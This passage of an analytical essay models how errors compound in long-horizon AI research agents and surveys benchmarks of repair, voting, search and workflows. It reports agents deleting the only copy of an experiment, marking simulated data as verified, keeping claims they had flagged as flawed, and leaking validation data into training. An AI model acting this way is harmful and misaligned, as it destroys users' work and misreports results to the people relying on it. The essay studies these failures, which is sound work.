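Repairs are also less likely to succeed when the agent notices mistakes late. Suppose it notices each mistake 20 steps later and has to redo all 20, with the usual 2% chance of a new mistake in each step and no further checking. Its repairs then work only two-thirds as often, and the chance of success over 100 steps falls from 67% to 39%.

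Mistakes may also make further mistakes more likely. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. In the first two fields, where every step was labelled, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Some of this increase probably comes from hard tasks, on which agents make more mistakes throughout.

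Some mistakes cannot be repaired. In one of these runs, which the benchmark scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a model that includes both repair and irreversible damage. A run is clean if it contains no uncorrected error, contaminated if it contains an error that the agent could still remove, and failed if the damage is permanent. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability ρ or fails with probability b. In matrix form, with rows for the current state and columns for the next one,

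$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1-q & q & 0 \\ \rho & 1-\rho-b & b \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of $K^N$ gives the chance of each state after N steps for a run that starts clean. Wang and colleagues use the illustrative values q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, which give the following results after 100 steps.

| Recovery chance per step, ρ | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 6% | 89% |
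| 0.05 | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 6% | 36% |
| 0.50 | 73% | 4% | 23% |

A contaminated run becomes clean before it fails with probability ρ/(ρ + b). This fraction replaces dr in the simpler formula. At ρ = 0.25 it is 0.83, which gives a lasting error rate of 0.5% and a success rate of 61%, close to the 64% of runs in the table that haven't failed. The effect of recovery therefore depends on the ratio of the recovery chance to the rate at which damage becomes permanent.

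In research, b may be very small for the most serious errors. A leaked test set doesn't crash anything, so the agent can carry on and write the paper. With b and ρ both at zero, every run finishes, but 95% are contaminated. The success rate for a research project is therefore the share of clean runs, and the share that finish is a poor measure of it.

### Evidence that agents leave mistakes in place

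In the main part of their study, Wang and colleagues trace errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The runs come from two public collections and involve question-answering and programming tasks, not research projects. For each run, they record the earliest fault that led to the final failure.

In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of all failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. Sometimes an agent acknowledged it. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms at those distances as verified.

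An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but only four responses removed part of the fault and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent got stuck the same way again. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in an estimated 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

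These figures can't be used as values for d and r because the sample contains only failures, and the study selects a fault that reached the end of the run. A fully repaired fault could not have been selected, so it is unsurprising that no response removed one. Wang and colleagues also mention errors that agents repaired before a different fault caused the failure.

Another weakness is that a language model, Claude, read each run and filled in the record, and nobody measured its agreement with human annotators on the same questions. As a partial check, Claude's location for the decisive mistake was within one step of the collection's human label in 59% of runs, although the two labels are defined slightly differently. Claude also estimated which remedies would have worked, but nobody reran the agents with the remedies in place to test these estimates.

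Rahman and colleagues provide a better estimate of recovery, because their sample includes successful runs and human annotators marked the first mistake. After that mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. The 30.5% figure probably understates how often agents repair a single mistake, since a later mistake can also cause the run to fail.

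Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Software agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered when the environment exposed them. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but got less useful feedback and stayed stuck. An agent's repair rate on programming tasks may therefore poorly predict its repair rate in research, where a bad experimental design produces no error message.

Outside reviewers also struggled to find the mistakes. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to locate the first mistake in each run, and the best results were 26.8% for software and 32.3% for computer use. On the easier question of whether a run had failed, some models flagged too many good runs and others missed too many failed ones.

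### Research agents that find a flaw and keep the claim

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* presents AutoResearchEval (August 2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks, most of them based on published papers in seven scientific fields. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task once, for 800 runs in total. The agents worked through six stages, from forming an idea to reviewing their own report. A judging agent then checked the code, data, logs and report from each run for 45 patterns of failure and found 12,712 instances, or about 16 per run.

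Only 7.9% of these were engineering problems such as crashes. In the most common pattern, seen in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a critical flaw while reviewing its own work but left the conclusion unchanged. For example, one agent compared a simple model for predicting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had hardly learned anything, with an R² of 0.076, and the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review. It neither retrained the network nor added a simple baseline, and it left the claim in the abstract.

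The researchers conclude that agents lack a "metacognitive loop" of checking results against the evidence, revising what doesn't hold up, and questioning the method. In the repair formula, the neural-network example counts as successful detection without repair. In other runs, the agent also failed to detect the error. In 72.1% of runs, the code didn't match the method in the report, which the agent could have discovered by comparing its own files.

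The 82.5% isn't an estimate of 1 − r, however, because the judge recorded only the flaws that remained, not the ones that agents fixed along the way. An agent that repaired twenty errors and left one could still count toward the figure. The researchers also treat the figure as less certain because it belongs to a group of patterns that human experts found harder to label. On a sample of 50 runs, the judge agreed fairly well with experts overall, but the researchers don't report its agreement on individual patterns.

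The design also can't show whether the problem lies in the models or in the harness, the software around them. The researchers attribute it to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. But each model ran in only one harness, and six of the eight used Claude Code. No harness required the agent to resolve the flaws its review identified before submitting the report. The researchers suggest such a rule but didn't test it or any other remedy. The rule might lead agents to repair many of the flaws they detect, without any change to the model, or it might lead them to write milder reviews. Fixed limits on time and computation may also have stopped some agents from revising their work.

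Few research systems seem to have a check that could provide this evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no language-model system with an externally validated check inside its research loop.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Agents don't have to be good at noticing their own mistakes if the system around them can correct errors. The classic argument comes from von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. Suppose three copies of a machine each give the wrong output with probability η, and another component passes on the majority output but malfunctions with probability ε. If all the errors are independent, the final output is wrong with probability

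$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

With η at 10% and ε at 1%, the error rate falls to 3.7%. Repeated rounds of voting bring it down to just over 1%. It can't fall below ε, because nothing corrects the last component's errors. If ε is one-sixth or more, repeated voting instead pushes the error rate towards 50%. Von Neumann's construction could guarantee control of errors in any network only if its components failed less than 0.73% of the time.

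Von Neumann got past the limit set by the last component by carrying each signal on a large bundle of lines and reading the bundle as a whole. He estimated in his lectures that if each basic component failed 0.5% of the time, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between errors. The calculation assumes a constant error rate that doesn't depend on earlier inputs, an assumption he called unrealistic.

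Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied the same idea to language models. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini made a single move, given only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The system sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

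If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of completing s steps with a required lead of k votes is

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

An agent that makes one error per thousand moves has practically no chance of completing the puzzle without voting. If each move must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance rises to 99.9%. At one error per hundred moves, the chance is only 34% with a three-vote lead but 99% with a four-vote lead. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total number of votes grows only a little faster than the number of moves.

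This result is a strong counterexample to the claim that small error rates make very long tasks impossible. A forecaster who applied pⁿ, knowing only that the model sometimes got single moves wrong, would have predicted certain failure.

### Why voting needs a certain kind of step

The method relied on several features of the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance, and each model call needed only the current position. Each move had one correct answer, so the system could compare answers by exact match. The researchers knew the correct answers and could therefore measure the model's error rate beforehand. Errors also rarely repeated. In two separate runs over 10,000 sampled steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice.

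Voting lowers accuracy when the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the correct one. If the correct answer has a 40% chance at a step and a single wrong answer has 60%, requiring a lead of three votes selects the correct answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it 2% of the time.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in a different puzzle, in which two rows of checkers swap places. Most moves were easy, but OpenAI's o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time once there were 12 checkers on each side. That version takes only 168 moves. Splitting the task into single moves also meant that no later call could correct an earlier one. Having the model predict eight moves ahead when its votes disagreed recovered some of the lost ability, since a wrong move can lead to contradictions later. The hard moves differed between models,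 so a vote among several models might also help.

Some research steps resemble the moves in the first puzzle. In the duplicate-review study, whether two reviews are near-copies is a small question that a model can answer many times, and the researcher can estimate its error rate from a labelled sample. Other steps can't be settled by a vote. If a model usually omits the control with randomly deleted reviews, a majority vote across its plans will omit it too.

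| Step in the duplicate-review study | What could expose a mistake |
|---|---|
| Keeping test reviews out of the training data | A search for near-copies across the two sets |
| Completing all fifteen runs | The logs |
| Calculating the averages and the spread | A separate recalculation |
| Copying the results into the paper | A comparison with the logs |
| Choosing the controls | A reviewer who understands the question |
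| Deciding what the results show | A reviewer who reads the code and the data |
| Choosing a question worth answering | Often nothing until other researchers respond |

*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well mechanical checks catch defects in research. Its program compares the numbers in a report with the logs and searches the code for warning signs such as invented data. The test covered 16 finished research folders, seven of which had serious defects. The program blocked five of the seven, one of them for an unrelated reason. It missed a script that divided by the wrong sample size and a conclusion that went beyond the results. It also blocked two of the nine sound folders. In one of these, the report described a result as 1.4598 points "below" another, while the log contained −1.4598.

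An auditing agent running in Codex read the same files with a list of possible defects. In each of three attempts, it identified all seven bad folders and passed all nine good ones. This suggests that a language model can catch some errors of reasoning that a fixed rule can't. But the sample is tiny, the researchers had planted five of the seven defects, and they had already seen these folders when they finalised the mechanical checks. In another audit that Yang and colleagues cite, AI reviewers missed 86.2% of fabricated claims.

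The steps that are hard to check limit what error correction can achieve. Suppose 90 of a project's 100 steps are easy to check, and the agent repairs every mistake in them. The other ten are judgements, like the choice of controls, each of which the agent gets wrong 10% of the time and never revises. It then completes 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its projects, and better checks on the first 90 steps can't raise that figure. A reviewer without the agent's blind spots who got it to correct half of its bad judgements would raise the figure to 60%.

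## Research as repeated search rather than a single chain

An agent that completes 35% of its projects can also retry a project from the start. If its runs are independent and someone can tell which ones succeeded, three runs give a 73% chance of at least one good result. Retrying differs from repair because the agent abandons the failed attempt instead of fixing it. Much research works this way, with the researcher proposing an idea, running it, evaluating the result, keeping or discarding it, and starting again.

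If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the pass@k, or chance of at least one success in k attempts, is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A single attempt with a 3% chance of success will almost certainly fail, but 100 such attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Similarly, six stages with pass rates of 0.80 each give one run a 26% chance of success, and ten runs raise the chance of at least one success to 95%. The multiplicative rule may therefore be accurate for single runs and still badly underestimate what an agent can achieve with a larger budget.

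The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so if each attempt costs c, a success costs c/p on average. Raising the uneven agent's planning score from 0.40 to 0.80 doubles p under the multiplicative rule and halves the average cost of a success. That saving is trivial if an attempt costs a few cents but large if it requires a week of computing.

### When the check makes mistakes

The formula for $P_k$ assumes that the agent recognises a success when it has one. Suppose instead that a check accepts a share s of right results and a share a of wrong ones. The share of accepted results that are right is then

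$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)a}$$

If p is 3%, a check that accepts every right result and 5% of wrong ones will pass about three right results and five wrong ones in 100 attempts. Only 38% of the accepted results are right. More attempts don't change this proportion, so an agent that submits the first result to pass the check can't be right more than 38% of the time, however large its budget.

The table shows how much several improvements would help an agent that stops at the first accepted result.

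| Change | Right result, 1 attempt allowed | Right result, 100 attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 38% |
| Attempts succeed twice as often (p = 6%) | 6% | 56% |
| Check accepts half as many wrong results (a = 2.5%) | 3% | 55% |
| Stricter check (s = 50%, a = 0.5%) | 1.5% | 65% |
| Perfect check | 3% | 95% |

With one attempt, a better check can't turn a wrong result into a right one, and a stricter check makes success less likely because it also rejects some right results. The stricter check helps more than doubling p when the agent makes 100 attempts, because the agent can lose half of its right results and still have enough left. For 95% of accepted results to be right, the check could pass only about one in 600 wrong results.

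An average of component scores gives evaluation the same weight no matter how much time or compute each attempt takes. When attempts take little of either, evaluation should count for much more than it does in the average, and skills that only raise the chance of a single attempt succeeding should count for less.

### Mathematics, where checking is strong

A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. When a statement is written in Lean, almost no wrong proofs of it pass, so a long search can succeed even if most attempts fail.

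On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of those problems got a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63% of the 372 problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases.

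The search here ran mostly across problems, with few attempts at each. The end-to-end score was only 9%, or 6% for full solutions. Yet Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. When the user doesn't mind which problems get solved, a low success rate can still produce a lot of important research if something filters out the failures. A check that let through 5% of the failures would have added about 180 wrong results to the 372.

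About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Another 14 needed repairs.

Lean checks the statement in the file, which may not be the theorem in the paper. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from the post, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code have files that don't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the files covered every main theorem. Counting every result with Lean code as a pass would therefore include some whose main theorem Lean didn't check.

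The attempts were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each unsolved problem used as much, including the failed attempts raises the cost about elevenfold, to between $1,000 and $11,000 per solved or partly solved problem. At least one major result, the proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably cost far more.

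### A tree search over programs

In machine learning, an agent usually has a score to guide its search instead of a proof checker. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) built agents that use scores to search for good programs and tested them on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent wins a medal if its final program reaches a threshold based on the human competitors' results.

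The agent keeps a tree of programs in which each new version hangs below the one it came from. A language model makes the new versions through a few fixed prompts, called operators. The draft operator writes a first program, debug repairs one that crashes, and improve tries to raise the score of one that works. Another rule, the search policy, decides which program to work on next. A greedy policy always picks the program with the best score so far. Monte Carlo tree search sometimes tries a less promising branch, in a loop of four steps:

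1. Start at the top of the tree and keep moving to the child with the highest value of U, until reaching a program with no children.
2. Apply an operator to that program five times to make five new versions, and debug any that crash.
3. Score each new version by cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and rotates through all five parts.
4. Use the new scores to update the average score and visit count of every program above them in the tree.

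The value that guides the first step is

$$U(v) = Q(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here Q(v) is the average score in the branch below program v, N(v) is the number of visits to v, and N(u) is the number of visits to its parent. The constant c sets how much the agent explores, and Toledo and colleagues mostly used 0.25. Suppose the parent has had 12 visits. One branch has an average score of 0.80 after ten visits, and another has 0.70 after two. Their values of U are 0.92 and 0.98, so the agent tries the second branch, which has a lower average but fewer visits.

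With the operators of an earlier agent, AIDE, tree search did no better than greedy search. Toledo and colleagues wrote new operators, which prompt the model for simple solutions before complex ones and show it only closely related earlier attempts, to keep its ideas varied. In July 2025, on 22 of the easier competitions, the new operators raised the medal rate of greedy search from 39.8% to 45.5%. The best agent combined them with tree search and reached 47.7%. These agents ran on DeepSeek R1 or OpenAI's o3.

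Search therefore couldn't make up for weak proposals. The surrounding software mattered at least as much as either search or proposal quality. Moving the AIDE agent with OpenAI's o1-preview into a more reliable environment raised its medal rate from 35.2% to 45.9%. A later version of the greedy agent, using o3 with more reasoning, won medals in 55.0% of attempts on the easier competitions and 31.6% of attempts on all 75.

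Newer systems do better. *AIRA_2* (March 2026) reported that its system, which uses Google's Gemini 3 models, reached an average percentile rank of 81.5% after 24 hours on a 30-competition version of the benchmark, compared with 72.7% for the strongest earlier system. Tripling the run time raised it only to 83.1%. We can't compare these figures directly with the 2025 ones, which are medal rates.

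*MARS* (2026) ran the older agents with newer models, which helps separate the effect of the model from that of the search. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro raised AIDE's medal rate from 15.6% to 17.8% and raised the rate for Toledo and colleagues' agent from 20.0% to 31.1%. An additive rule predicts equal gains, so the larger gain with the better search system is evidence against it. But the standard errors are large enough that the difference between the gains could be due to chance.

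### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Toledo and colleagues' agents chose their final program by its cross-validation score, but medals depended on separate test data. Choosing the program that scored best on the test data would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had often found a better program but did not select it.

Longer searches made this worse. In runs of about 90 hours, validation scores kept rising, but the tree-search agent's medal rate began to fall after about 50 hours. The greedy agent's medal rate peaked at about 53% and then fell too.

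We would expect this from choosing the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose the agent in the duplicate-review project tries 100 ways of removing near-copies, none of which helps, and each measured accuracy has a standard error of half a point. On average, the best-looking method will appear about 1.25 points better than it is, which is enough to pass the project's one-point threshold. With ten methods, the average exaggeration is about 0.8 points. The usual remedy is to measure the winner again on fresh data, which requires more runs. Toledo and colleagues found that the agent they tested could also recover about ten points of medal rate by submitting its three best programs instead of one, but a researcher has to settle on one conclusion.

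### Choosing experiments when each one is expensive

If a run takes more than an hour of GPU time, an agent can't try thousands of ideas, so it matters which ones it picks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the skill of choosing experiments separately from coding. The model under test reads a machine-learning task and describes an experiment. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the results. The model under test then designs the next experiment. The loop ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

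The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent. The best human attempt at each task serves as the baseline.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure efficiency as a ratio of computing time. Because two runs rarely end with the same score, they compare the runs at the lower of the two final scores. The run that ended there is counted at its full 40 hours, and the other at the time it took to reach that score. If the model needed 20 hours to reach the expert's final score, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert needed 10 hours to reach the model's final score, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. They take the geometric mean over six runs per task and then over tasks. Once a model has passed the expert's best score, the direct comparison doesn't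 measure how far past it the model went. For recent models, they therefore compare with Claude Opus 5.0 first and convert the ratio into expert units.

In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This figure covers seven of the eight tasks because the model refused one. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

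The model was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, but its final results were only 14% better, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. The efficiency figure measures speed, not the quality of the research. The two figures are compatible because late improvements are hard to find, so a model can reach a good score in half the time and then gain little from the remaining hours.

*TasteVal* also compares experiment design alone with design and coding combined. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.84 when it designed the experiments and a separate copy coded them, and 0.80 when one agent did both. These results show no sign of a loss from joining the two skills, although the confidence interval for the ratio of the two multipliers runs from 0.69 to 1.67. The tasks also leave out choosing the question and writing the paper.

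Most of the models' ideas recombined known methods. A model classified 540 final submissions from 18 models and found no components new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so this isn't a weakness of the models relative to people on these tasks. Forty hours on one GPU may favour known methods.

### Noise, leaks and shared blind spots

Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run. If each idea had a 3% chance of working, 24 attempts would give a 52% chance of at least one success, compared with 95% for 100 attempts. In *AIM*, which describes a system for managing research ideas, Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) note that getting reliable evidence about an idea takes most of the resources in automated research, while proposing one takes few.

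In the strongest human runs in *TasteVal*, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Feedback can also be missing altogether. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts in the comparison had still seen their scores.

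Judging an idea before running the experiment would save computing time, but it is a weak check. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and looked for pairs on which researchers agree. Even so, Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal only 77% of the time.

Some errors raise the score, and a search will select for them. Suppose each version of the duplicate-review program has a 5% chance of leaking test reviews into the training data, and a leak always raises the measured accuracy above that of any version without one. By the same formula that made success almost certain, an agent that makes 100 versions and keeps the best has a 99.4% chance of choosing a leaky one.

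Auditing each result before it can influence the search reduces this danger. *AIM* has an auditing agent that discards results obtained by exploiting the scoring program, although the wasted run still counts against the budget. In *TasteVal*, a model audited every run and people confirmed the violations. A third of all invalid submissions were invalid because of training on the validation data. The audit found no violations in the final submissions of the four leading models.

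An audit doesn't help when every attempt has the same flaw. Suppose an agent has a 6% chance per attempt on half of its projects and no chance on the other half, because it always leaves out an essential control. Its average is still 3%, but 100 attempts at each project would succeed on only 50% of projects, compared with 95% if every project had the same 3% chance. After 50 failed attempts at a project, the chance that the agent can do it has dropped from 50% to about 4%. Another 50 attempts would almost certainly be wasted, and the budget would be better spent on a different model or a person who makes different mistakes.

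## Workflows written by people and what they supply to the agent

In Toledo and colleagues' competition agents, language models wrote the programs, but people designed the search. Many research agents follow a longer script of this kind, called a workflow, which covers the whole project. The people who write the workflow supply part of the integration skill that an agent without one would need. They decide the order of the steps, the format in which each step passes on its results, the checks along the way and the rule for stopping.

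### AutoResearchClaw's 23 stages

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system that divides a project into 23 stages. The first eight stages go from a topic to hypotheses, the next seven from an experiment plan to a decision about the results, and the last eight produce and check the paper.

Each stage has a contract that lists the inputs it needs, the outputs it must produce and the criteria for accepting them. The hypothesis stage, for example, must produce at least two falsifiable hypotheses, each with a measurable prediction, a condition under which it fails and a list of baselines. The next stage needs a plan with fields for datasets, baselines, ablations, metrics, risks and computing budget. An agent that filled in these fields for the duplicate-review project would have to state a threshold and name its comparisons, but it could still omit the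 control with randomly deleted reviews.

| Part of the integration | What the designers fixed | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 23 stages in sequence | The content of each stage |
| Handover | Required fields for each input and output | What to write in the fields |
| Checks | Numbers in the results must match the logs, and citations must exist | Whether the numbers answer the question |
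| Stopping | At most ten rounds of experiments per set of hypotheses, and two sets | Whether to proceed, refine the experiment or change direction |

Once the published algorithm reaches either limit, it drafts the paper, even if the model's last decision was to refine the experiment or change direction.

Liu and colleagues first tried 12 stages, which put several jobs into a single model call, such as searching the literature, screening it and extracting the findings. The intermediate results were poor, and the problems compounded in later stages. With more than 30 stages, the system did too much work reconstructing the context for each call. They arrived at 23 by trial and error and don't report scores for the rejected versions, so other numbers may work just as well.

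The instructions also contain a lot of research knowledge. Those for writing code, which run to about 1,700 lines, require a small pilot run to check that the conditions produce different results. They also tell the agent to run every condition once before repeating any, so that an interrupted experiment is still informative. A plain agent would have to come up with these precautions itself.

### The AI Scientist with and without templates

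*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., *Nature*, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that takes machine-learning projects from an idea to a finished paper. The system has two modes, which differ in how much people supply.

In the template-based mode, a person provides working code for a simple training run, such as training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare, so the agent has a working experiment before it plans anything. The agent proposes variations, plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. If one crashes, the agent tries up to four times to repair it.

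In the template-free mode, the system writes its own starting code but still follows a sequence of stages that people designed. It gets a prototype working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and then does ablations. The prototype stage ends when the code runs. Tuning ends when training has stabilised and the code has worked on at least two datasets. The other two stages end when their computing budgets run out.

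The team submitted three papers from the template-free mode to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned for any AI-written paper. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

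This result showed that a system with a human-written workflow can produce a paper of workshop standard without anyone editing the idea, code or text. It is weaker evidence of how often the system succeeds alone, because people kept the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the three papers partly on whether the code correctly implemented the idea. They did the checking that a long search depends on. A success rate for the system would also have to count the ideas and papers they discarded.

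The workshop's acceptance standard was also fairly low. It accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted. The organizers wanted interesting negative results, and the accepted paper reported them. The team's researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

### Mixed evidence on whether workflows help

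A test by AutoResearchClaw's own designers suggests that a structured workflow helps. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues ran three research systems on 25 machine-learning topics, all with GPT-5.3-codex and the same time limits. AutoResearchClaw scored 0.596 out of 1 without human help, compared with 0.511 for AIDE-ML and 0.419 for AI Scientist v2, an earlier version of the template-free system. It was no better than AIDE-ML at writing code (0.938 against 0.958). Its lead came from getting experiments to run and analysing the results, which is where its repairs and checks should help. But the scoring may favour AutoResearchClaw, because its designers also built the benchmark, and half of the score is for analysis, including an explicit verdict on each hypothesis, which their workflow requires.

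Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the workflow on ten topics, giving each version three attempts per topic. The full system completed papers on all ten topics, but without automatic repair it completed only six. Without the debates in which several agents criticise the hypotheses and results, it still completed all ten, but average quality fell from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10. Without either, it completed four. They call this interaction super-additive, which is true of completion. For quality, the losses from removing debate (1.37) and repair (0.79) add up almost exactly to the combined loss of 2.15, although these averages cover only the papers that each version completed.

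None of this compares the workflow with a plain general-purpose agent. Jiang and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026 on the brain-decoding project described earlier, using GPT-5.5 throughout. The next table shows the average scores out of 100, with the stages grouped into three parts.

| System | Design and planning | Execution | Analysis and writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Codex | 56 | 41 | 40 | 45.0 |
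| Codex with ARIS skills | 54 | 36 | 43 | 43.0 |
| Codex with Orchestra skills | 52 | 31 | 41 | 39.2 |
| DeepScientist | 59 | 21 | 44 | 37.3 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 41 | 18 | 0 | 21.4 |

DeepScientist, which has its own research workflow, did slightly better than plain Codex on everything except the experiments, where it did so much worse that it finished nearly eight points behind overall. A workflow that improves plans and reports may therefore lower the overall score.

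The pipeline errors that stopped AutoResearchClaw account for most of its deficit against plain Codex, but it was already 15 points behind in design and planning. If it had matched plain Codex in the other two parts, it would have scored about 40.

The size of the projects may explain why its results differed between the two tests. The topics in its designers' benchmark take less than ten minutes to run on one processor core, while the brain-decoding project comes with a GPU and a 72-hour limit. A workflow tested on small experiments may need changes before it can handle a large one.

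Replacing GPT-5.5 in plain Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score to 63.4, and GPT-6 Astra raised it to 70.6. On this project, a newer model helped far more than any of the added structure. Jiang and colleagues call the comparison between scaffolds descriptive because the systems also differed in their instructions and host software. With two runs each, the two-point gap between ARIS and plain Codex is little evidence of a real difference.

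### Newer models in older workflows

On AstaBench, by contrast, the specialised agent Asta v0 had the highest overall score in 2025, 53.0%. GPT-5 came second with 44.0% using ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. Bragg and colleagues attribute the lead to tools designed for research, but note that Asta v0 took much more engineering. Asta v0 also used different models for different tasks, they report, so the nine-point lead isn't purely an effect of the workflow.

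Replacing OpenAI's o3 with GPT-5 in the simple loop raised scores by 21.1 points on the harder set of whole projects and 24.8 points on running experiments from research repositories, but by five points or less on most of the benchmarks. Specialised agents for literature questions, data analysis and coding did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for this common loop, making it less adaptable to other workflows. If so, specialised workflows may become less valuable as models improve.

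By September 2026, the simple loop had overtaken the specialised agents on the harder projects. Li and colleagues list scores of 65.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 in a customised ReAct loop and 56.8% for Asta v0, which still mainly used a model from May 2025. But GPT-5.5 scored only 38.8% in the same loop, hardly more than GPT-5's 38.2%. A baseline that makes up its results without running experiments scores 25.4%. GPT-5.5 cost about $2 per project and Opus 4.7 about $11, so part of the gap may come from how much work each model did.

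### Qiushi Engine as a counterexample

Qiushi Engine has the best score in that list, 81.6%, and completed more whole projects than any of the official agents tested in 2025. Its elaborate workflow has separate functions for planning, building, running and repairing, and verifying. After every substantive step, it records what it learned, what remains unresolved and what to do next, so that later agents can continue the work.

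The system described in *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* (2026) has no fixed sequence of stages, unlike AutoResearchClaw, and can return to exploration when an approach fails. The paper calls it "adaptive rather than pipeline-bound". The system's designers mainly supplied the handovers and checks, and left more of the ordering to the model. It tried to declare the work finished an average of 4.7 times per project.

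Qiushi Engine's lead could come from this structure, but the comparison isn't controlled. The official agents used different models, many of them older, and Qiushi Engine had its own tools and computing environment. A person also chose one of four modes, such as coding or discovery, for each project, though average scores were similar across the three modes with more than one project. Li and colleagues evaluated their own system and leave controlled comparisons of different models to future work.

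The difference in completion rates could also be due to chance. If the two systems were equally good, a gap as large as four completions versus one out of 40 would occur about a third of the time. The 16-point lead in average score is much harder to attribute to chance, but it reflects the whole combination of model, workflow and tools.

### Testing the model and the workflow separately

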